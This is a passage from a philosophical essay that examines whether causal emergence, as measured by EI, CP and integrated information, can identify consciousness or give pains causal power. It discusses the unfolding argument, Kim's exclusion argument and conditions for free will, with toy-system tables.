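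The identity claim also needs to specify which measure of emergence it uses. The four systems below each have two elements that are either on or off. The gains are the largest that any macroscale achieves, and CP is calculated in its determinism version. The feature V is parity in the first three rows and "both on" in the last.

| What happens at each step | Gain in EI | Gain in CP | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
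| The parity stays the same, and the rest is random | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| The first element stays the same, and the second is random | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Neither element changes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Both on" stays as it is, and the other three states mix at random | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

The last system is the only one in which all three measures indicate emergence. They disagree about the other three, and the first two systems differ only in how their states are labelled. Brain data produce a similar conflict, since propofol lowers measures based on synergy and raises dynamical independence. A defender can legitimately choose one measure and treat the others as rival theories, but the choice needs support from facts about experience, and so far researchers have chosen on mathematical grounds.

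The scale claim is more modest than the identity claim, but a measure can peak at the wrong scale. Suppose that someone who is awake has one chance in 10,000 of being asleep a second later, and that someone asleep has the same chance of waking. A description of the brain with just two states, awake and asleep, then has a CP above 0.99, so no other description can do much better. But waking experience includes toothaches, blue skies and much else that this description omits. EI does better here because a description with two states can't score more than 1 bit, but the revised theory no longer uses EI.

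The revised theory also gives up the idea of one privileged scale. Hoel suggests that a person might have free will if psychological states made the largest causal contributions to their behaviour. This may be a sensible condition for being in control, but it doesn't show which scale a person experiences. For example, the brain controls breathing and balance mostly without the person experiencing it.

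There is a further difficulty with time. EI and CP are averages over every state a system can be in, so if waking and dreamless sleep are different states of one brain, the brain has the same score in both. The identity claim would make people as conscious in dreamless sleep as when they are awake. A defender has two good answers. The chemistry of sleep changes how neurons respond to one another, so an analyst could give the sleeping brain its own transition matrix. Alternatively, one could use the contribution of the present state alone, which the 2017 paper calls its *effect information*. In the system with seven random states and one fixed state, the values in bits are:

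| Present state | Microscale | Macroscale |
|---|---|---|
| One of the seven random states | 0.19 | 1 |
| The fixed state | 3 | 1 |

This system would be causally emergent while in the random group but not while in the fixed state. Although the score changes from moment to moment, as experience does, it is still only a number.

### What a number leaves out

The theory of causal emergence doesn't explain what makes the experience of seeing red different from that of seeing blue, and the two brain states might have identical scores. A high score also doesn't explain why there is any experience at all, since one can follow every step of the calculation for a neural circuit without finding a reason why it should feel like something to be that circuit. Philosophers call this the *explanatory gap*. According to Turing Church, Hoel similarly complains in his book that IIT doesn't explain why "neurons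 squirting chemicals at one another" should come with experience.

The usual defence is that identities don't need explaining, since nobody asks why H<sub>2</sub>O is water once they know that it is. But people accept that identity because the properties of H<sub>2</sub>O molecules explain how water behaves, including when it boils and freezes. They would have the same reason to accept a theory of consciousness that explained the features of experience, but a single number explains very few of them.

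IIT goes further by identifying each experience with a whole structure of causes and effects, not only with a value of Φ. Two experiences can then have the same Φ but different structures, which addresses, at least in principle, the difference between red and blue. Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, accept that aim but ask how the theory defines an experience such as seeing orange and how anyone could establish its structure. They also find a tension in IIT, because its proponents hold that experience comes first and that physical things exist only in relation to it, yet explain experience by the causal structure of physical systems.

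Luppi and colleagues propose something between a single number and a full structure. They liken researchers who speak of "bat consciousness" to alchemists, who knew lead and gold only by their surface properties, and want to compare human and bat brains by their mixtures of synergy, transfer and redundancy. They don't expect to learn what a given bat feels at a given moment. This approach could reveal regular connections between information and broad kinds of experience, which would be a real advance. But it would not close the gap, because someone would still have to find out from human reports what each mixture is like.

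### The unfolding argument

An experimenter who wants to know whether someone saw a picture has to ask them or use another sign that reliably matches people's reports. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use this fact against every theory that explains consciousness by causal structure. An experiment, they say, is a function that turns inputs, such as pictures or magnetic pulses to the brain, into reports. Theorems about neural networks show that a *recurrent* network, in which signals travel in loops, and a *feedforward* network, in which they only travel forward, can both approximate any such function as closely as one likes. Any recurrent network therefore has a feedforward twin that gives the same reports, though it may need many more neurons.

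Under IIT, the recurrent network has a Φ above zero and is conscious, while its twin has a Φ of zero and is not. Suppose one robot has the recurrent network and a second robot has the twin. Every experiment that supports IIT on one robot refutes it on the other. If researchers trust the reports, the theory is false. If they discount the second robot's reports because its Φ is zero, they are assuming the theory in order to test it. Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal structure theories are "either false or outside the realm of science".

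The argument against the identity claim doesn't need any theorem about networks. Suppose one lamp is on while the eight-state system is in any of its seven random states and off while it is in the fixed one. A second lamp is controlled by a device with only two states, each of which leads to itself, and is on in one state and off in the other. No one watching the lamps could tell them apart, but the first device has 0.46 bits of causal emergence and the second has none.

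*A response to the unfolding argument* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2020) summarises one reply from IIT's defenders. They say the argument assumes what they deny, that only behaviour or function matters to consciousness. They also say it is fair to use what we know about the inside of a human being when judging whether a machine is conscious. This is a strong point. We ignore a recording of someone saying "I'm in pain" because we know how a recording works. But the reply doesn't show which facts about the inside matter, and supporters of any rival theory of causal structure could use the same defence.

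Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, respond that the defence is self-defeating. If two systems can give identical reports when only one is conscious, then consciousness makes no difference to reports, and nobody can trust reports of experience, including those on which IIT bases its axioms. I think this goes too far, since reports could be reliable in people, whose brains have the right structure, even if they are unreliable in specially built twins.

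Another reply is that the argument proves too much. Hoel and the mathematician Johannes Kleiner extended it from networks to any system that can stand in for another, and Hoel now also applies it to theories based on computation. For any program, there is a shortest program that gives the same outputs. A theory on which the two programs can differ in consciousness fails in the same way as IIT. A theory on which they never differ depends only on inputs and outputs, so its predictions come from the same data as the reports meant to test them, and no experiment could refute it.

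An argument that threatens nearly every theory of consciousness may have a false premise. Critics have disputed the premise that measures of brain activity can't serve as evidence of consciousness. Doerig and colleagues defend it by saying that the relation between brain activity and consciousness is what needs to be explained. But they accept other measurements that reliably go with reports, and a brain signal could meet that standard in people who can speak and then help assess consciousness in people who can't.

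Hoel tries to avoid this problem by proposing that consciousness depends on continual learning. A feedforward network with fixed connections can't replace a brain whose connections keep changing, because the same input will produce different outputs as the brain learns. The proposal doesn't support the claim that consciousness is causal emergence, since the eight-state system has causal emergence and never learns.

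The weaker reading, that measures of emergence are correlates of consciousness, avoids the unfolding argument because it concerns only human brains and makes no prediction about feedforward networks with the same input-output behaviour. But it requires the measures to track what people report across waking, dreaming and anaesthesia.

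## Whether causal emergence gives conscious states a causal role

A measure that only tracks consciousness could be useful even if experiences had no effects, but Hoel has claimed more for causal emergence. In 2017 he told Quanta Magazine that someone who says "my atoms made me do it" may be provably wrong, and the article gave the psychological state of a brain as an example of a macrostate with extra causal power. He also prefers to avoid metaphysics. When a reader on the forum of FQXi, the Foundational Questions Institute, raised purpose in nature, Hoel replied that he tries to explain the appearance of purpose "without coming to overt metaphysical conclusions". If he could establish this causal power while avoiding metaphysics, a calculation could show that pains and decisions have effects without anyone first having to settle what experience is.

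### The argument

In the earlier example of the hand in ice water, N is the exact neural state of the person in pain, and M is a macrostate that N realises, such as a certain number of cells firing in each of several groups.

1. *Bridge.* The pain is M, or the pain and M always occur together.
2. *Gain.* M scores higher than N.
3. *Power.* The score measures causal power.
4. *Survival.* If M has more causal power than N, then N does not exclude M as a cause.

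A defender concludes from these premises that the pain makes the hand move. The argument does not require new forces or reject Kim's premise of Completeness.

### Bridge: the same numbers with and without experience

If the pain is M, it causes whatever M causes. That does not follow if the pain only accompanies M. A warning light comes on whenever an engine overheats, but the light does not make the engine seize up.

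EI and CP are calculated from the probabilities of moving between states, without regard to how a state feels. Suppose that M hurts in one person and feels like nothing in another, whose neurons behave in exactly the same way. Both brains have the same transition matrix and therefore the same scores. A physicalist may well deny that the second person is possible, but the scores don't support that denial.

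The analyst could try to include the pain as a separate variable. There are then four combinations, of which only the first and the last ever occur:

| Combination | Does the hand move, if only M acts? | Does the hand move, if only the pain acts? |
|---|---|---|
| M with pain | Yes | Yes |
| M without pain | Yes | No |
| Pain without M | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

To compute EI, the analyst has to set all four combinations of M and the pain equally often, and so has to fill in two rows that nobody has observed. Someone who thinks only M causes the movement will fill them in so that M carries 1 bit about the movement and the pain carries none. Someone who thinks only the pain causes it will get the reverse. The two observed rows are consistent with both views, so a dualist or an epiphenomenalist can accept every result in the theory.

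Aaronson is happy to say that he scratched his nose because it itched, and sees no conflict between this and the fact that his nose consists of particles. But he says this on the condition that we set aside the hard problem of consciousness, and an argument about conscious states can't do that. Hoel made a similar distinction in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, where he lists mental causation among the topics that people have confused with causal emergence.

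The natural reply is to accept that the pain is M and deny that this is extravagant. Physicists identify the heat of a gas with the motion of its molecules, rather than treating heat as something extra that accompanies the motion. This identity explains why rubbing warms the hands and why a gas expands when heated, whereas a law connecting two separate things would itself need explaining. If M explained in the same way why the pain throbs, spreads up the arm and makes it hard to think about anything else, scientists would have the same reason to say that the pain is M.

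This is a good reply, because it turns the identity into a hypothesis that evidence could support. But the hypothesis is still a claim about what experience is, and dualists reject it. The evidence for it would come from matching the details of pain to the details of M, and a high score is not evidence of that kind. The philosopher Saul Kripke also argued that pain differs from heat. People who seem to imagine molecular motion without heat are really imagining motion that nobody feels as warm. The thought of M without pain can't be explained away in the same way, because a pain that nobody feels is not a pain. A defender can answer that what people can imagine is a poor guide to what is possible, but this answer is also philosophical.

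Causal emergence still matters if we accept that the pain is M. The pain is then a physical state, which removes the special difficulty about minds. But N might still exclude M as a cause, just as a list of which neurons are firing might exclude the number firing. Causal emergence bears on this general problem, and would bear on it equally if M were the temperature of a room.

### Gain: scores for scales and scores for states

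Nobody has tested this premise in a brain. Finding a high-scoring macroscale in a brain would not establish it, because EI and CP are averages over a whole scale and the argument is about one state. In the system with seven random states and one fixed state, the version of CP based on sufficiency and necessity rises from 0.14 to 1 when the analyst groups the seven. The fixed state contributes nothing to this rise. It always leads to itself and no other state leads to it, so its transition scores 1 at both scales. The whole gain comes from transitions among the random states, each of which scores only 0.02 at the microscale. If the pain were the fixed state, the system would be causally emergent but the pain would have no more causal power at the macroscale than at the microscale.

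A defender therefore needs a score for the step from this pain to this movement. The measures that Comolatti and Hoel collected can provide one, since most of them apply to single transitions. Albantakis and colleagues' method can also provide one, and they used it to find the cause of a simulated agent's move to the left. They had a complete record of all 72 logic gates over 32 time steps, and they stress that such a record shows what happened but not what caused what. This distinction is fair, and it matters for Kim's argument, because Kim quickly infers that N causes the movement from the fact that N fixes it. But a defender of Kim could use the same method to look for causes at the microscale.

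### Power: a relation in a model or a power in the world

At the start of *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, Hoel treats the role of macroscales as a question of which causal model to choose and sets the philosophical problem aside. In that sense, the claim that M has more causal power than N means that a model with M as a variable gives more information about the results of interventions, given certain rules about how often to intervene. Kim could accept that, and it is close to Dewhurst's reading of the theory. By the end of the paper, Hoel makes the stronger claim that higher scales can have "causal influence above and beyond the microscale".

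Bill Stubbs, a reader on the FQXi forum, noticed a similar tension in an essay by Hoel. The essay states that describing an agent in terms of atoms will "always be a failure of causal model fitting". Stubbs found this hard to reconcile with another statement in the essay and asked how agents emerge from the physics beneath them. The quoted sentence is about models, and a list of atoms could be a very poor description of a decision even if the atoms alone caused it.

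One way to get from a good model to a real cause is to hold that causation consists only in what would happen under interventions, which is roughly how scientists use the idea when they run a randomised trial. On this view M is a cause. But the view also removes the reason for comparing scores, because a variable in one model can be a cause without preventing a variable in another model from being one too. M would be a cause even if it scored lower than N, as the XOR circuit's macroscale scores lower than its microscale.

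The other way is to hold that a cause has a power to bring about its effect, as a flame has the power to melt wax. On this view, a higher score helps only if it shows that M can do something that N can't. But an experimenter who puts the brain into N also puts it into M, so N is enough to bring about anything that M would bring about in that brain. Comolatti and Hoel found gains across many measures, but all of these measures start from conditional probabilities, so the gains do not show that any of them captures a power of this stronger kind.

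### Survival: displacing the microscale or sharing with it

Under the 2013 theory, only the level with the highest EI causes anything, so N does not move the hand, and the pain, if it is M, does. In *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, Hoel blames the restriction to one scale on habits that he, Albantakis and Tononi had formed while working on IIT, which also selects a single scale.

If the macroscale displaces the microscale, some microscale events are left without a cause. In the version of the eight-state system whose seven random states have different probabilities, the macroscale has the higher EI, so on this theory it does all the causing. But the matrix shows that the present microstate influences which of the seven states comes next, and the macrostate does not. If the microstates cause nothing, nothing influences which of the seven comes next. In the brain, the pain would make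 the hand move, but the exact pattern of firing that followed would have no cause. This contradicts Completeness, which the theory was supposed to respect. Hoel now calls it counterintuitive that the first theory could exclude a microscale whose states differ in their effects.

In the 2026 theory, the microscale keeps its own score and each higher scale adds only what it gains over the finer ones. Hoel compares this to cutting up a pie fairly. N and M can then both be causes of what happens next, and no effect goes without a cause. However, the size of each slice depends on who is served first. For the original eight-state system, with the determinism version of CP and only two scales in play, the shares are:

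| Order of counting | Eight microstates | Two macrostates |
|---|---|---|
| Microscale first, as in the theory | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Macroscale first | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Starting at the microscale is a sensible convention, because the microscale fixes all the other scales. But if the pain's share of the causation depends on a convention, that share is hard to see as a fact about the pain. The fixed total of causation divided among the scales also resembles the fixed amount of work that Block thought made the exclusion principle appealing.

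Sharing also leaves the core of Kim's argument untouched. Kim needs N to be sufficient for the hand's movement, not for everything else the brain does next. Each of the seven random states is sufficient for the system to stay in the group. Its score is low because it doesn't determine which of the seven comes next, and because any of the other six would also have kept the system in the group. N could likewise have a low score and be fully sufficient for the movement, so anyone who believes that one sufficient cause makes others redundant will still say that M is redundant. It is reasonable to hold, as List and Menzies do, that necessity matters as much as sufficiency for causation, but the scores count against Kim only for someone who already holds this view.

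### If the fundamental laws are reversible

The Gain premise fails completely if the fundamental laws are reversible, because no macroscale can have higher EI or CP than a permutation. Hoel answers that real systems are open to outside noise. A small example shows how far this answer succeeds.

Suppose a system has four states. It moves at random among the first three and stays in the fourth if it starts there. The randomness comes from a neighbouring dial with three positions. When the system is in one of its first three states, it takes the state matching the dial's position, and the dial moves to the position matching the system's old state. When the system is in its fourth state, neither changes. The system and dial together have 12 states, and no two lead to the same next state, so the pair is reversible. The macroscale records only whether the system is in its fourth state.

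| What the analyst includes | EI, all states | EI, two macrostates | CP, all states | CP, two macrostates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system, with the dial at a random position | 0.81 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| The system, with the dial held still before each step | 0.81 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| The system and the dial | 3.58 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hoel is right that an open system can show causal emergence inside a reversible world. The gain remains even if the analyst holds the dial still instead of treating the surroundings as noise. The first three states then all lead to the same state, so the gain comes from degeneracy. But it disappears when the analyst counts the dial as part of the system. Under the 2026 theory, the macroscale in the last row contributes nothing, although it behaves exactly as it does in the other rows. A pain would thus have extra causal power if the system's border were drawn around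 the brain, but not if the border were drawn widely enough.

Hoel also answers that physics may contain real uncertainty. Chaotic systems can amplify very small amounts of chance, and some physical systems may be provably undecidable, meaning that no procedure can work out their behaviour in every case. Chance would help his argument if it exists at the most basic physical level, but physicists disagree about whether quantum events supply it. Undecidability would not help, because a system can be undecidable even when each of its states has exactly one successor and one predecessor.

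His second answer is the earlier point that causation does not apply to a model of the entire universe, because nobody could intervene on it from outside. This follows from an interventionist view of causation, whose supporters can reasonably say that every causal claim presupposes a border. On this view, Kim cannot use the universe as a whole to exclude the pain. But if causal claims always depend on a border, then so does the claim that M scores higher than N, and the theory needs a reason for drawing the border around a brain alone rather than around the brain and its surroundings.

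### A theory that states its metaphysics openly

IIT has such a reason, since it puts the border of a conscious system where integrated information is highest. Its proponents also do not try to be neutral. In *Only what exists can cause*, an essay on free will, Tononi, Albantakis, Koch and others begin with the claim that one's own experience exists, which nobody can doubt because doubting is an experience. They then infer that a world outside experience exists, because this is a good explanation. On their view, to exist physically is to have cause–effect power, which means being able both to be affected and to have effects. Physical existence involves nothing more, so mass and charge are not further properties underlying what a thing does.

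Plato's *Sophist* contains a similar principle, under which a thing exists if it can either act or be acted on. Tononi and colleagues require both, and they add that a conscious system must both act on itself and be acted on by itself. They hold that what exists for itself exists absolutely, and that everything else exists only relative to something or someone else.

The theory settles the Bridge premise by identifying an experience with the causal structure of the system that has it. It deals with exclusion by denying that N competes with the pain as a cause. On this view, only what exists can cause, and single neurons do not exist in their own right while they are part of a larger conscious whole. The essay concludes that "we—not our neurons or atoms—are the cause of our willed actions". The result does not depend on noise, since the simulated agent has a higher Φ at the macroscale even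 though all its gates are deterministic. The proof that no macroscale can beat a permutation applies to EI and CP but not to Φ.

But IIT's conclusion that the conscious whole is the cause comes mostly from its definitions. If existing means having causal power, and the conscious whole is what exists most, then it follows that the whole is the cause. A critic who thinks that neurons exist whether or not they belong to something larger has no reason to accept these definitions. Tononi and colleagues also hold that a complete explanation should start from the smallest units that can take and make a difference, and they derive the powers of every larger unit from those units' transition probabilities. It is odd for the units that supply all the probabilities to cause nothing themselves. IIT's proponents can reply that the probabilities only record what an observer finds when manipulating the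 units, and that physical existence amounts to nothing more than this. Whether that is acceptable depends on one's view of physics in general.

### Conditions for free will

Hoel has kept free will out of his papers because he expects the subject to overshadow everything else. In the post that announced the new theory, he calls causal emergence necessary for a definition of free will. He proposes the condition that a person's causal contributions are top-heavy, with psychological states making the largest ones. In *Engineering Emergence*, he and Jansma require only that the scale of psychology, or of the neural correlates of consciousness, adds significantly to the workings of the brain and body. They warn that brain implants designed to merge people with AI could remove this contribution.

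In the system of two separate cycles, the microscale contributes 0.76 and the single macroscale 0.24. A brain built like this might satisfy the weaker condition but would fail the stronger one. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the system of two random groups of four states is top-heavy and nobody would say it has a will.

A more serious problem is that both conditions are easier to meet when a system's parts are unreliable. In the system with two groups of four states, the macroscale's gain in CP shrinks to zero as the system becomes more likely to stay in its current state, although the macroscale behaves identically. If the groups were two psychological states, a person whose neurons became perfectly reliable would think and act exactly as before but lose a necessary condition for freedom. Hoel could say that the neurons really have taken control, but it would be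 strange if freedom depended on noise that makes no difference to what the person thinks or does.

The conditions also reintroduce the Bridge premise. Someone who thinks that experience only accompanies the neural correlates of consciousness can accept that those correlates contribute causally.

Tononi and colleagues start from the experience of choosing. They divide deciding to raise a hand, their example, into imagining alternatives, envisaging reasons for one or another, coming to a decision and controlling the action. They argue that all four are essential and belong to the conscious person, not the neurons. Because this account includes reasons, it is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by free will than a distribution of scores is. The argument also depends on all of IIT, so anyone who rejects the theory's account of existence cannot rely on the argument.

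### What each position has to accept

Causal emergence is neutral about experience only if it is treated as a method of choosing models, and in that case it does not show that a pain has any effects. On all the positions below, the pain and the neural state occur together.

| Position | What moves the hand | What one has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Causal emergence as a choice of model | Left open | That interventions are the right way to study causes |
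| Epiphenomenalism | The neural state, at whichever scale | That experience is distinct from any brain state and has no physical effects |
| Kim's reduction | N, which is the pain if a causal role defines pain | The exclusion principle, a different property of pain for each physical basis, and a part of feeling that the account leaves out |
| Strong emergence | The pain itself | That neurons sometimes behave differently from how their physical causes alone would make them behave |
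| Pain as a difference-maker | The pain, if small changes to N would have left the movement unchanged | That making a difference is enough for causing |
| The 2013 theory, with the pain identical to M | M, while N is excluded | The identity, even weights at each scale, one causal level, and a microscale that is not a permutation |
| The 2026 theory, with the pain identical to M | M and N together | The identity, CP as a measure of causal power, a rule for sharing, and a border that leaves some noise or degeneracy inside |
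| Integrated information theory | The conscious whole, so far as the cause lies within its border | That physical existence is causal power, that experience is a causal structure, and that only one scale counts |
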